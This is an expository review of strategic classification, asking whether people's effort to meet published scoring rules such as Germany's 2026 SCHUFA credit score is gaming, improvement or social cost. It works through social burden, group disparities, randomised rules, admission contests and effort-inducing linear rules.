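# When people adapt to a published scoring rule: is their effort a benefit or a social cost?

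## Published scoring rules, the responses to them, and what an evaluation is for

Lenders, universities, employers and online platforms score people to decide whom to accept, and many publish part or all of their scoring rule. People who know the rule can change what they do to score better. Economists have long studied such responses, and machine learning researchers have studied them under the name "strategic classification" since the mid-2010s. Some researchers treat the effort people spend on a better score as a social cost to minimize, while others think it can benefit both the institution and the people it scores.

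Germany's largest credit bureau, SCHUFA, now publishes its full scoring rule. The private company holds data on about 68 million people, and banks, phone companies and online shops check its score before they lend or sell on account. *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* (Huertas, 2026) describes how the company replaced a formula with roughly 250 inputs with a twelve-criterion one on 17 March 2026. Each criterion carries points that people can add up themselves, on a scale that SCHUFA puts at 100 to 999. *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026) lists all twelve. A person gets 264 points for a clean payment record, more than for any other criterion. They get 117 for a year without any inquiry or new contract for a current account or credit card, 94 for twenty years at the same address, and 55 for an ongoing mortgage.

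SCHUFA is the evaluator, the party that sets and publishes the rule, although the banks that use the score also look at their own data. The people it scores are the subjects. A feature is anything the evaluator can observe and score, such as the number of recent card applications. True quality is what the evaluator wants to know but cannot observe directly, in this case whether a person will pay what they owe. Some features, such as a record of past defaults, are closely tied to true quality. Others are less closely tied to it. For example, SCHUFA gives points for staying at one address because people who have moved recently have payment difficulties more often.

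Suppose that a bank lends to anyone with at least 700 points under SCHUFA's rule, and that a borrower has 690. The cut-off is invented, but the point values are SCHUFA's. She applied for a credit card eleven months ago, and that one application leaves her with 82 points instead of 117. Her only instalment loan is still open, so she gets no points for credit status, where a loan repaid in good order would earn 19. She can get past 700 either by waiting until the card application is more than twelve months old or by paying off the loan early. Waiting means some weeks without the money, and early repayment uses up savings. Her best response is the change in features that gives her the largest benefit after subtracting what she gives up to make it. She therefore picks the step that requires the smaller sacrifice, or does nothing if either sacrifice would outweigh the value of the new loan to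 her. She has no reason to take both steps, because the bank in this example gives nothing extra for points above 700.

Cost in this sense is whatever the person being scored gives up. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), reviews cases that came to advice centres between March and May 2026. People report feeling forced to fit their contracts and changes of provider to the score, and one objects to losing points for leaving a bank to save on fees. Anyone who stays with the expensive account to keep the points bears that cost in fees. The federation picked out especially striking cases, so they don't show how common the behaviour is.

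### The standard model

Most later work starts from the model in *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still presents as the common formulation. The evaluator knows what it costs subjects to change their features. It first publishes a rule $f$ that maps features $x$ to accept or reject, and it cannot revise the rule afterwards. The subject sees the rule and may change her features from $x$ to $x'$ at a cost $c(x,x')$. The evaluator then applies the rule to the features she now has. This is a Stackelberg game, in which the first player commits to a move and the second responds to it.

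The subject's utility is acceptance minus cost. In the notation of Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, who write 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection,

$$u_x(f,x') = f(x') - c(x,x').$$

Her best response, $\Delta(x)$, is the $x'$ that maximizes this. A subject whom the rule already accepts keeps her current features. A subject whom it rejects finds the features that would get her accepted at the lowest cost, and adopts them if that cost is less than the value of acceptance.

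Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with books. The number of books in a household correlates strongly with how well the children do at school, so a school could in theory use it for admissions, and parents could then buy books nobody reads. Suppose admission is worth €2,000 to every family, a second-hand book costs €5, and the school admits children from homes with at least 500 books. Any family with more than 100 but fewer than 500 books will buy enough to reach 500, since this costs less than €2,000. A school that foresees this can require 900 books instead, which only families that started with more than 500 will find worthwhile.

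The evaluator's payoff is accuracy after the response:

$$\Pr\left[h(x) = f(\Delta(x))\right],$$

where $h$ gives the correct decision. The two sides of the equation refer to different features. The rule judges the subject on the features she has after her response, but $h$ judges her on those she started with. Within the model, then, no purchase, course of study or repaid debt can turn an unqualified subject into a qualified one. For unread books that seems right. It is much less obvious for the borrower who clears an old loan before taking on a new one.

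The model also assumes that subjects know the rule and their own costs, and always find the best response. Milli and colleagues make the same assumption but think real people are unlikely to satisfy it.

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, the number of books at home predicts school results as long as nobody buys books just to raise the number. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, for his 1975 article on British monetary policy.

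Hardt and colleagues note that worry about gaming is a common reason for keeping scoring rules secret. They do not trust secrecy as a defence, because rules leak and outsiders can work out a good deal from the decisions they observe. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. In Europe the law also limits secrecy. Huertas traces the SCHUFA reform to rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, which give people a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated credit decision. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that an evaluator can usually disclose a considerable amount without making gaming possible, since gaming requires, among other things, features that are loose proxies for what the evaluator wants to measure.

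### Gaming and improvement

Strategic effort is time, money or work that a subject spends because the rule rewards it. It is gaming if it raises the score without changing true quality, as when parents buy the attic full of unread books. It is improvement if it raises the score by raising true quality. *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a student who gets a higher mark in a college admission test by learning the material.

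Behaviour can count as gaming without being dishonest. Hardt and colleagues use the term for conduct that breaks no rule, and Kleinberg and Raghavan group cheating on a test with the legal study of test-taking tricks, because neither teaches the student anything the teacher wanted taught. A subject who gets a wrongly recorded default deleted is harder to classify, because her score rises and becomes more accurate while her true quality stays the same. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* excludes such corrections by reserving "gaming" for behaviour that makes people look more eligible than they are.

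The same change in a feature can be gaming in one person and improvement in another. SCHUFA gives 24 points to someone with no credit card, none for a card less than six months old, 59 once the card is five years old and 81 after fifteen years. The company reasons that an old card shows its holder has met an obligation over a long time. A person who takes out a card and leaves it in a drawer will have 35 more points after five years than if she had no card, and it is hard to see how the card has made her more likely to repay a loan. Someone else may have used a card of the same age every month and learned to keep track of what she owes. Both get the same points because this criterion records only the card's age. Kleinberg and Raghavan build their model around this difficulty, that the evaluator sees features but not the effort behind them.

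### Four purposes and their welfare functions

Whether effort counts as a loss depends on the welfare function, a formula that specifies whose gains and costs count and with what weight. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) interprets even plain accuracy as a welfare function, one that counts how many people receive a correct prediction, regardless of who they are. Evaluations serve at least four purposes, and each suggests a different welfare function.

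An evaluator may want to select people who are already qualified. The natural measure for this is accuracy after people have responded to the rule, which is the payoff in the standard model, perhaps with a heavier penalty for granting bad loans than for refusing good ones. This measure gives no weight to what subjects spend on responding. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) keeps selection as the aim even where subjects can improve. It looks for rules that accept as many qualified people and as few unqualified ones as possible, and contrasts this with earlier work that maximised total improvement.

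That earlier work takes the purpose to be motivating people to become qualified. Haghtalab and colleagues give the example of an insurer that sets premiums by driver training and by how sharply a car accelerates and brakes. Drivers adjust, and some of them become safer. The formula here is the average true quality of the population after it has responded, which in the notation above is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[h(\Delta(x))\right].$$

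Now $h$ applies to the changed features, so effort can count as a gain. A rule that sorted drivers badly but made all of them more careful would score well on this formula and poorly on accuracy. The formula also leaves out the subjects' costs, although they enter the model through the best response. A small gain in safety would therefore still count as a gain even if it came at great expense to drivers. SCHUFA has a somewhat similar aim, since Huertas reports that "influenceability" was one of its four guiding principles for the new score. But a person can influence a score without becoming a safer borrower.

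Other evaluations serve people who want a correct answer about themselves, even an unwelcome one. A patient gains nothing by manipulating a screening test to get a clean result, and a borrower who asks whether she can afford a mortgage is badly served by a false yes. For such people, welfare is better measured by adding up the correct answers, each weighted by its value to the person who receives it, than by acceptance minus cost. *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (2026) compared rules trained for accuracy with rules trained for this kind of welfare on a public income-prediction dataset. In one set of tests, training for welfare produced a significant gain in welfare with a relatively small loss of accuracy. In another, the two kinds of rules differed much more, by 23% in welfare and 21% in accuracy.

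The fourth purpose is to divide a fixed number of places. A university with 100 places and 300 applicants admits 100 whatever the applicants do. If every applicant spends €500 on coaching that teaches only the format of the test, and the ranking doesn't change, they spend €150,000 in total and the same 100 get in. Coaching that taught some mathematics would leave all 300 better educated, including the 200 who are rejected. A suitable formula takes the value of the places to those admitted, subtracts the effort of all applicants, and adds any improvement in true quality that the effort produced.

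*Classification in Equilibrium* (2025) finds that the best rule stays simple, with one or two cut-offs, with or without a limit on the number of places. But the choice among these aims affects how subjects behave as well as how their effort is counted, and some aims make a harmful outcome inevitable.

### Two accounts of strategic effort

On one account, strategic effort is a social cost. It makes the evaluator's decisions less accurate, and when the evaluator regains accuracy with a stricter rule, qualified subjects bear the cost. In the school example, a family that already owned 600 books must buy 300 more to reach the new bar of 900. Milli and colleagues argue that research on strategic classification had considered only the evaluator's side, and they propose to measure the subjects' side by the social burden, the average cost that qualified subjects would have to bear to be accepted.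 Their practical example is American lending, where creditworthy people open credit lines just to raise their scores. Work in this tradition often assumes that gaming costs less than honest effort. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026), which looks for a way around the problem, describes improvement under that assumption as infeasible without outside help such as subsidies. An evaluator who accepts this account will try to limit strategic effort, for instance by settling for a lower bar and somewhat less accuracy.

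On the other account, effort can benefit both the evaluator and the subject. Kleinberg and Raghavan object to treating every attempt to improve one's features as gaming. A job applicant can prepare for an interview by memorising answers found online or by learning things that will make her better at the job, and the second benefits both her and the employer. A rule that nobody could influence would prevent gaming, but it would also give up the chance to encourage that learning. Haghtalab and colleagues extend the argument to whole populations, since an evaluation might raise their general level of qualification. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) calls the assumption that all effort is gaming the "pessimistic viewpoint". The evaluator's task, on this account, is to find rules that reward improvement. Some effort may be useful even if it improves nobody.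 In signalling, the effort is easier for better-qualified subjects, so making it is evidence of being qualified.

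## Models in which effort changes only the score

The case for treating strategic effort as a social cost rests largely on a theorem by Milli and colleagues. Like the standard model, the theorem assumes that each subject's true quality is fixed.

### Why a stricter rule costs qualified people more

Features are imperfect evidence of true quality, since two people with identical credit files can turn out differently. Write $y=1$ for a subject who will repay and $y=0$ for one who will not. The likelihood of a good outcome for someone with features $x$ is then

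$$\ell(x)=\Pr(y=1\mid x).$$

Milli and colleagues assume that moving to features with a higher likelihood of a positive outcome has a cost, which rises the further a subject moves. They assume that moving to features with a lower likelihood is free, because paying back loans is harder than going bankrupt.

Under these assumptions every rule, however complicated, is equivalent to a single cut-off $\tau$, the lowest likelihood among the features it accepts. No rejected subject will aim higher than $\tau$, because going higher costs more and brings no extra benefit. A rejected subject who starts above $\tau$ can move down to it at no cost. The rule therefore ends up accepting the same people, at the same cost to them, as a rule that accepts everyone with a likelihood of at least $\tau$.

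If nobody responded to the rule, the most accurate cut-off would be 0.5, which accepts whoever is more likely than not to repay. Once people respond, that cut-off also accepts people who start a little below it. The evaluator can exclude them by raising the cut-off, as the school did when it asked for 900 books instead of 500. Accuracy rises until the cut-off reaches some value $\tau^*$, then falls because the rule starts to reject people who are more likely than not to repay.

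Each rise in the cut-off also means that qualified subjects below it have further to go. Milli and colleagues measure this with the social burden,

$$\mathcal{B}_+(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x':\,f(x')=1} c(x,x')\;\Big|\;y=1\Big].$$

The minimum is the lowest cost at which a qualified subject can be accepted, and it is zero if the rule accepts her already. The burden never falls as the cut-off rises. Any rule more accurate than the 0.5 cut-off therefore imposes a higher burden, and the most accurate rule imposes the highest burden of any cut-off between 0.5 and $\tau^*$.

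Most earlier work had considered only the two ends of that range. Milli and colleagues expect the right choice to lie between them in most practical cases. One of their examples is an aid organisation that uses a model to decide who gets help after a disaster. People in real need may find it very hard to change their features, so a strict rule would be cruel, but a lax one would let false claims use up the supplies.

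The theorem is limited by its assumption that all features are interchangeable, so that reaching a given likelihood takes the same effort by any route. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) drops this assumption, because a student can raise a test score with a preparatory course but can't change last year's grades. An evaluator might then be able to give the grades more weight instead of raising the cut-off for everyone, an option that a model with a single cut-off on likelihood cannot represent.

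### Effort spent and wrong decisions

People who call gaming wasteful may mean that subjects spend effort on it, or that it leads the evaluator to accept and reject the wrong people. These two harms are easy to distinguish in a small example from *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020). Applicants have marks from 1 to 100, and those with 50 or more are qualified. Each extra mark takes effort equivalent to a third of the value of acceptance, so nobody will try to gain more than two marks.

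The table shows the results of four cut-offs for a hundred applicants, one at each mark. The unit of effort is the value of one acceptance.

| Cut-off | Unqualified accepted | Qualified rejected | Effort spent by unqualified | Effort spent by qualified | Effort all qualified would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 51 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 52 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
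| 53 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In this example, raising the cut-off from 50 to 52 removes both wrong decisions and leaves total effort at 1. It shifts the effort from the unqualified applicants with 48 and 49 marks to the qualified applicants with 50 and 51, who should have got in without it. Total effort would rise if more applicants stood just above the original cut-off than just below it.

The social burden is the last column divided by the number of qualified applicants, 51. Once the cut-off reaches 53, it exceeds the effort that qualified applicants actually spend, because the applicant with 50 marks would need effort equal to the full value of acceptance and gives up. At a cut-off of 60 she would need more than three times that much, and the burden includes all of it even though she would never spend it.

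Milli and colleagues chose this measure knowingly. The obvious alternative is realised utility, which is what qualified subjects have left after responding as well as they can:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[u_x(f,\Delta(x))\mid y=1\right].$$

Milli and colleagues define the burden as the least effort that qualified people need to be accepted, whether or not they find the easiest way. Realised utility is a meaningful measure only if people respond as well as they can, which Milli and colleagues doubt. They leave unqualified people out of the burden because easier acceptance may not help them, since a loan that someone cannot repay can harm them for years. The trade-off with accuracy also holds if realised utility is used instead.

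Braverman and Garg object that a high burden may have little to do with strategic behaviour. Some people who would repay face a large burden even when the evaluator does nothing about gaming, because their features make them look like poor risks. Braverman and Garg therefore count only the effort that qualified subjects actually make, and subtract it from accuracy to get what they call efficiency. This seems the better measure of waste, provided that people respond roughly as the model predicts. The burden is more useful for seeing whom a rule keeps out, since someone who gives up makes no effort but is still rejected.

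### American credit scores

Milli and colleagues illustrate the burden with 301,536 American credit scores from a 2007 Federal Reserve report, rescaled to 0–100. A borrower counts as having defaulted if she fell at least 90 days behind on any account during the following 18 to 24 months. Lenders typically require a score of about 58 on this scale for a loan at the best rates. Among borrowers who repaid, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, and at every score, the share at or below it was at least as large in the Black group.

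The data contain no information about what it costs to raise a score. Milli and colleagues assume that each point costs the same amount, $\alpha$, to everyone and at every level, which they call a coarse model. Let $F_B(s)$ and $F_W(s)$ be the shares of repaying Black and white borrowers with scores up to $s$. The difference between the two groups' burdens at a cut-off of $\tau$ is then

$$\mathcal{G}(\tau)=\alpha\int_0^{\tau}\left[F_B(s)-F_W(s)\right]ds.$$

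Raising the cut-off by one point adds $\alpha$ to the burden of every repaying borrower below it. A larger share of the Black borrowers are below it, so each point widens the gap, and by more when $\alpha$ is larger.

The credit records supply only the two distributions. They are a single snapshot in which nobody is responding to a new cut-off, and the growth of the gap is calculated from the distributions and the assumed cost. The study is good evidence that, under a stricter cut-off, more creditworthy borrowers who are Black than who are white would have to raise their scores to qualify. It doesn't show how much money or time that would take.

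In a further calculation, Milli and colleagues assume that Black borrowers also need more effort to gain each point. They consider this plausible because one way to reduce debt is to earn more, and a persistent wage gap makes that harder for Black workers. The gap between the two groups then grows even faster, but the ratio of their effort per point is again an assumption.

### When one group pays more for the same effort

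A gap can arise even if two groups are identical in every feature. Suppose that any change costs group $b$ exactly $k$ times what it costs group $a$, with $k$ greater than 1. Every qualified member of group $b$ then faces $k$ times the burden of her counterpart in group $a$, and the gap is

$$\mathcal{B}_{+,b}(\tau)-\mathcal{B}_{+,a}(\tau)=(k-1)\,\mathcal{B}_{+,a}(\tau).$$

The burden on group $a$ rises with the cut-off, so the gap does too. In the example with marks, suppose there is a second group of a hundred applicants for whom each mark requires effort equal to the full value of acceptance, instead of a third of it as in the first group, so that $k=3$. At a cut-off of 52, the qualified members of the first group would need 1 unit of effort in total, and those of the second would need 3.

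Nobody in the second group will make that effort, because raising a score by even one mark costs them as much as acceptance is worth. The cut-off of 52 makes no mistakes in the first group but wrongly rejects two qualified people in the second. A cut-off of 50 makes no mistakes in the second group but wrongly accepts two unqualified people in the first, and 51 produces one mistake of each kind. Hu and colleagues prove that whenever an evaluator has to use one rule for both groups, any rule worth considering wrongly accepts people only from the group with lower costs and wrongly rejects people only from the group with higher costs. The result also holds when there are many features, at least when costs rise in proportion to the change.

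High costs are a disadvantage here only because both groups face the same rule. Braverman and Garg point out that if the evaluator could set a separate rule for each group, the high-cost group would do better, because its members' features are more reliable. In the example, a cut-off of 50 for that group would lead to no mistakes and no effort. But law and common ideas of fairness often forbid separate rules, and an evaluator may not know who belongs to which group.

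Hu and colleagues show that paying part of the disadvantaged group's costs can backfire. In their example, two groups of equal size have features spread evenly between 0 and 1. Members of the low-cost group are qualified from 0.4 and members of the high-cost group from 0.3, to allow for a test on which disadvantaged people get lower marks at the same ability. Moving from one feature value to another costs the difference in $8\sqrt{x}+x$ for the low-cost group and in $12\sqrt{x}$ for the high-cost group.

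Without a subsidy, the evaluator does best with a cut-off of about 0.398. This classifies the high-cost group perfectly but wrongly accepts members of the low-cost group who start between 0.272 and 0.4. With a subsidy, the evaluator does best by paying about 44% of the high-cost group's cost of effort and raising the cut-off to about 0.546. This keeps out the unqualified members of the low-cost group but turns away qualified members of the high-cost group who start between 0.3 and 0.348.

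Applicants whom the rule still accepts also pay more. Before the subsidy, a member of the high-cost group who starts at 0.36 spent 0.37 of the value of acceptance. She now spends 0.93, even though the evaluator pays almost half of the cost. No applicant in either group gains, and some in each lose. Only the evaluator is better off, because wrong decisions fall from 6.4% of applicants to 2.4%.

The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. Hu and colleagues give further examples with simpler costs, including one where the evaluator weighs wrongful rejections twice as heavily as wrongful acceptances. They also find cases in which the evaluator and both groups would all prefer that nobody could change their features. In the worked case, the subsidy causes harm because it gives the evaluator a reason to raise the cut-off. The evaluator can avoid this harm by offering the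 subsidy with a promise to keep classifying people as before.

### Replacing the cut-off with a lottery

Applicants try to cross a cut-off because one more mark can turn certain rejection into certain acceptance. Braverman and Garg propose making the chance of acceptance rise gradually instead. In the example with marks, the evaluator could accept a third of applicants with 49 marks, two thirds of those with 50, and everyone with 51 or more. An extra mark then raises an applicant's chance of acceptance by at most a third, which is just enough to offset the effort of gaining it, so nobody has a reason to make the effort.

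The expected number of wrong decisions under this lottery is two thirds, because it has a one-third chance of accepting the applicant with 49 marks and a one-third chance of rejecting the one with 50. The cut-off of 52 produced no wrong decisions but required 1 unit of effort from qualified applicants. If a wrong decision counts as much as the loss of one acceptance, the lottery has the smaller total loss. The applicant with 50 marks should prefer it too. Under the cut-off she got in, but had only a third of the value of acceptance left after her effort. The lottery gives her a two-thirds chance of acceptance with no effort, which is worth twice as much.

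Braverman and Garg prove that when features lie on a single scale, costs behave regularly, and true quality does not change, there is always a maximally efficient rule under which nobody changes anything. The proof assumes that effort counts at least as heavily as accuracy. If it counts for less, letting people make some effort can be better. In the example of the marks, the cut-off of 52 would beat the lottery if effort counted for half as much.

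Lotteries can also make decisions more accurate. Suppose half of all applicants are unqualified but can make themselves look exactly like the qualified half, through effort worth half as much to them as acceptance. Any fixed cut-off is then right only half the time, because it can't separate the two groups. An evaluator who accepts everyone who looks qualified and a random half of those who don't gives the unqualified no reason to change how they look, and is right 75% of the time. Geary and Gouk (2025) show in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* that the best randomised rule is always at least as accurate as the best fixed rule, and sometimes more accurate.

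The lottery works only if the evaluator commits to it. Once applicants have left their features unchanged, the evaluator can see their true marks and could drop the lottery and accept everyone with 50 or more. Applicants who foresee this will start changing their features again. Braverman and Garg prove that any lottery more accurate than the best fixed rule gives the evaluator this incentive to abandon it. The law may also rule out a lottery by requiring identical decisions for people with identical features. And where many universities share the same applicants, no single university has much reason to keep using a lottery for the benefit of all.

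Braverman and Garg suggest making the features less precise, for instance by restricting what the evaluator may see. It is easier to hold an institution to a coarse measurement than to make it ignore a precise one it already has. If the noise is large enough, nobody in either of two groups finds gaming worthwhile, and the difference in the groups' costs of gaming no longer affects who gets in. In one of their examples, the noise equalises accuracy between the groups and raises it overall.

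### A fixed number of places

The rules so far can accept any number of people, but when a university has a fixed number of places, one applicant's gain is another's loss. Competition among applicants raises the score needed for admission, so the university does not have to raise it to counter gaming.

*Strategic ranking* (Liu, Garg and Borgs, 2022) models applicants who differ in skill. An applicant's score depends on her skill and effort, and the school gives each rank a chance of admission. In equilibrium, where no applicant can do better by changing only her own effort, the school admits exactly the people it would have admitted if nobody had made any effort. A more skilled applicant needs less effort to reach any given score, so if a score is worth reaching for someone less skilled, it is worth at least matching for her. Each applicant above the cut-off makes just enough effort that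 those below would not gain by overtaking her.

Competition in this model therefore produces no wrong decisions at all, and the whole of the waste is effort. The functions that Liu and colleagues use as an illustration show how large it can be. Skill rises in proportion to rank, the score is skill times the square root of effort, and the cost of effort is its square. The school admits the top 20%. Their formula for equilibrium effort then gives an applicant at rank $\theta$, where 1 is the top, a cost of

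$$\left(\frac{0.8}{\theta}\right)^4 \quad\text{for } \theta\ge 0.8.$$

The last applicant admitted puts in effort equal to the full value of her place, and even the best applicant puts in effort equal to 41% of it. On average, the people admitted put in effort equal to 65% of a place's value to keep places they would have had anyway. If the school instead drew lots among the top 40%, giving each a one-in-two chance, total effort would fall to 39% of the value of all the places. A lottery among all applicants would reduce effort to zero, and applicants as a group like this rule best.

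Whether the school should agree depends on how it interprets the scores. Liu and colleagues assume that test results correlate with productivity, so the school values high scores among those it admits and society values them among everybody. If the school can set only one cut-off and one probability of admission above it, it does best by admitting the top applicants with certainty. Society can do better with some randomness, because more people then have a reason to try. If the increase in scores comes only from coaching, neither the school nor society gains from it, and only the applicants' costs remain.

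The ranking stays accurate only if everyone competes on equal terms. Liu and colleagues also consider two groups with the same skills, one of which gets a higher score from the same effort because its schools are better. Applicants from the other group rank below equally skilled applicants from the first. Some of them lose their places, and those who still get in have worked harder to do so. More randomness narrows the difference in welfare between equally skilled applicants who would have a chance of admission in either group. A full lottery admits more of the disadvantaged group than any rule with a single cut-off.

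When places differ in quality, full lotteries have the drawback of sending strong students to weak universities and weak students to strong ones. Olszewski and Siegel (2016), in *Pareto Improvements in the Contest for College Admissions*, state that telling universities less about students' performance lowers welfare by making the matching worse, but raises it by reducing effort. In the later version of the study, Krishna, Lychagin and colleagues (2025) examine when the reduction in effort is large enough to benefit every student, including those who get a worse place.

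They propose giving everyone within some range of ranks the same score, then drawing lots within that group for the places its members would have shared anyway. Suppose that abilities and the values of places both run from 0 to 1, and that many students are able, with a share $x^2$ of all students below ability $x$. In the ordinary contest the best student gets a place worth 1, but she has to spend 2/3 on preparation to stay ahead of her many close rivals, which leaves her 1/3. In a lottery over all places she doesn't prepare and can expect a place worth 1/2, so even she gains. The net gain of a student of ability 0.5 rises from 0.04 to 0.25.

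If able students are rare, with a share $\sqrt{x}$ below ability $x$, the best student has few close rivals and spends only 1/3. She would then lose from the lottery. The general condition compares two averages. Let $v(x)$ be the value of the place that a student of ability $x$ gets in the ordinary contest, and $F(x)$ the share of students below that ability. Pooling everyone between abilities $a$ and $b$ harms nobody exactly when

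$$\frac{\int_a^b v(x)\,dF(x)}{F(b)-F(a)}\;\ge\;\frac{\int_a^b v(x)\,dx}{b-a}.$$

The left side is the average place in the group's lottery. Multiplying each side by $b-a$ gives how much better off the group's best student is than its weakest, under pooling on the left and in the ordinary contest on the right. The group's best student has the most to lose from pooling, so if she gains, everyone in the group does.

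Krishna and colleagues applied this to Turkey, where a central exam decides university admission. They had no direct data on the cost of effort, so they inferred it from students' choices of school and private tuition and their decisions to retake the exam. In a contest simulated with these estimates, pooling roughly the lowest 63% of scores harmed nobody and raised applicants' utility by about 32%. A more cautious policy, which doesn't require estimating what each university place is worth, pools about 52%. Participants in a laboratory contest with the same parameters behaved broadly as the theory predicts, although a few just above the pooled range made choices that cost them a little money.

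These costs have a better foundation than the single figure per point in the credit study, but they still depend on the model, which assumes that all students agree on which universities are best and can choose their score exactly. The result that nobody loses also holds only before the draw. A student who draws a poor place may well wish that the old examination had decided. The calculation also counts only students, not universities that might want the strongest applicants.

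Coarse rules like this may also suit other aims. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) finds that the best rule has at most two steps for a broad range of organisers' views about how to distribute rewards. It relates this result to university admissions and funding schemes that already combine selection on merit with a lottery.

### If the effort improves people

All of these results assume that effort does not improve true quality. Milli and colleagues write that the burden on qualified people may be acceptable if the rule also leads unqualified people to improve. They refer to Kleinberg and Raghavan for how one might design such a rule.

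This concession appears in a review of related work, but it changes the conclusion. Suppose, in the example with marks, that the applicants with 48 and 49 gain their extra marks by learning the material, and are qualified by the time they reach 50. The cut-off of 50 then makes no mistakes, so the evaluator has no reason to raise it, and people who were qualified from the start need no extra effort. The two applicants spend 1 unit of effort between them and gain two acceptances worth 2, and the evaluator gains two qualified entrants. Accuracy and burden no longer conflict, although the rule and the effort needed to raise a mark are the same as before.

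The theorem is still correct, since it applies only where quality is fixed, but we can't tell from the burden whether quality is fixed. A month spent learning mathematics adds as much to the burden as a month spent learning the layout of the answer sheet, if both take the same effort and raise the score equally. Anyone who uses the burden to measure harm therefore has to show separately that the effort taught people nothing of value.

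Krishna and colleagues count only the cost of preparation that remains after subtracting any direct benefit. They consider this reasonable for cram schools in East Asia, where students learn by rote and practise techniques for one particular test. They think it is less suitable for countries where universities also consider school performance and activities that are worthwhile in themselves. Even there, the useful part of the effort may be small. They cite Bodoh-Creed and Hickman, who allow for effort to be productive in American admissions and still find that, for most students, most of that effort is wasted.

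Even if effort did improve people, it would still matter that some groups find it harder than others. Hu and colleagues accept that some of what they call manipulation makes people better qualified, but they think this could make matters worse for a disadvantaged group. If only better-off people have the means to make the effort, they become more qualified as well as higher-scoring, and the evaluator's preference for them then looks justified by the facts.

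## Models in which effort can raise true quality

A teacher wants her students to learn but sees only their marks, which they can raise by studying or by cheating. Kleinberg and Raghavan work out when a rule based only on marks can still get a student to study.

### Dividing a fixed amount of effort

In their model a subject has a fixed budget of effort, $B$, to divide among several actions. Write $e_j$ for the effort she puts into action $j$, and $a_{ji}$ for the rate at which that action feeds feature $i$. One action can feed several features, and several actions can feed the same one:

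$$F_i=\phi_i\Big(\sum_j a_{ji}\,e_j\Big),\qquad \sum_j e_j\le B.$$

Each function $\phi_i$ rises with effort but never at an increasing rate, so the tenth hour adds no more than the first. The evaluator knows the rates and the functions but observes only the features. It publishes a rule that turns the features into a score, and the subject divides her effort to maximize that score.

The evaluator wants a particular pattern of effort, such as ten hours of studying and no cheating, and looks for a rule that makes it a best response. Kleinberg and Raghavan consider only monotone rules, under which raising a feature never lowers the score and there is always some feature that can be raised to increase it. The simplest monotone rules are linear, like a course grade that is 40% test and 60% homework. Others might include bonuses for doing well in everything or steps at particular marks. The main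 theorem is that if any monotone rule can induce a given pattern of effort, some linear rule can too. There is also an efficient procedure for finding the weights.

The proof depends on whether the subject can replace the desired effort with something cheaper. Take one unit of effort on the desired action $j$, and look for the smallest total effort on any mix of actions that does at least as much for every feature:

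$$\kappa_j=\min_{y\ge 0}\ \sum_k y_k\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_k a_{ki}\,y_k\ge a_{ji}\ \text{ for every feature } i.$$

This number cannot exceed 1, because a unit of effort on action $j$ can always replace itself. If it is below 1, the subject can get the same features with less effort and use the effort she saves to raise her score further. She will do so under every monotone rule, so no such rule can induce action $j$. If it equals 1, she cannot save effort this way, and Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the features can be weighted so that no other action raises the score more per unit of effort than action $j$.

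### The classroom example

Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both the test mark and the homework mark. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test mark only, and an hour of copying homework adds 3 points to the homework mark only. The table shows what a student can do with ten hours.

| Use of ten hours | Test | Homework | Score if the test counts 50% | Score if the test counts 80% |
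|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Cheating in the test | 30 | 0 | 15 | 24 |
| Copying homework | 0 | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| Five hours each of cheating and copying | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Studying is the only action that raises both marks, although cheating raises the test mark faster and copying raises the homework mark faster. Replacing one hour of studying would take 2/3 of an hour of cheating and 2/3 of an hour of copying, or 4/3 hours in total, so suitable weights can induce the student to study. If the test has weight $\beta$ and homework has weight $1-\beta$, an hour of studying earns 2 points, an hour of cheating earns $3\beta$ and an hour of copying earns $3(1-\beta)$. Studying is a best response when neither $3\beta$ nor $3(1-\beta)$ exceeds 2, that is, when $\beta$ lies between 1/3 and 2/3.

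Suppose that studying adds only 1 to each mark. The student can then get the same marks as from an hour of studying with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, and has 20 minutes left over. For studying to be worthwhile, $\beta$ would have to be both at most 1/3 and at least 2/3, so no weights can make it worthwhile. By the theorem, no other monotone rule can either.

These calculations assume that each hour adds as much as the last. Diminishing returns don't change whether the teacher can induce studying, but they do change the right weights. If the homework mark has almost stopped rising after ten hours of studying, the teacher has to give homework more weight to keep the balance.

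If no weights work, the teacher can reduce the return to cheating and copying or add a third piece of work. If better supervision cut that return from 3 to 2, replacing an hour of studying would again take a full hour of cheating and copying, and equal weights would be just enough. A third piece of work, such as an oral examination, would also be enough if studying helped with it and cheating in it took separate effort. Kleinberg and Raghavan apply the same reasoning to restaurants on a review site. An owner can buy good reviews or pay people to check in, but better food raises both the rating and the number of visitors, so a balanced ranking favours better food.

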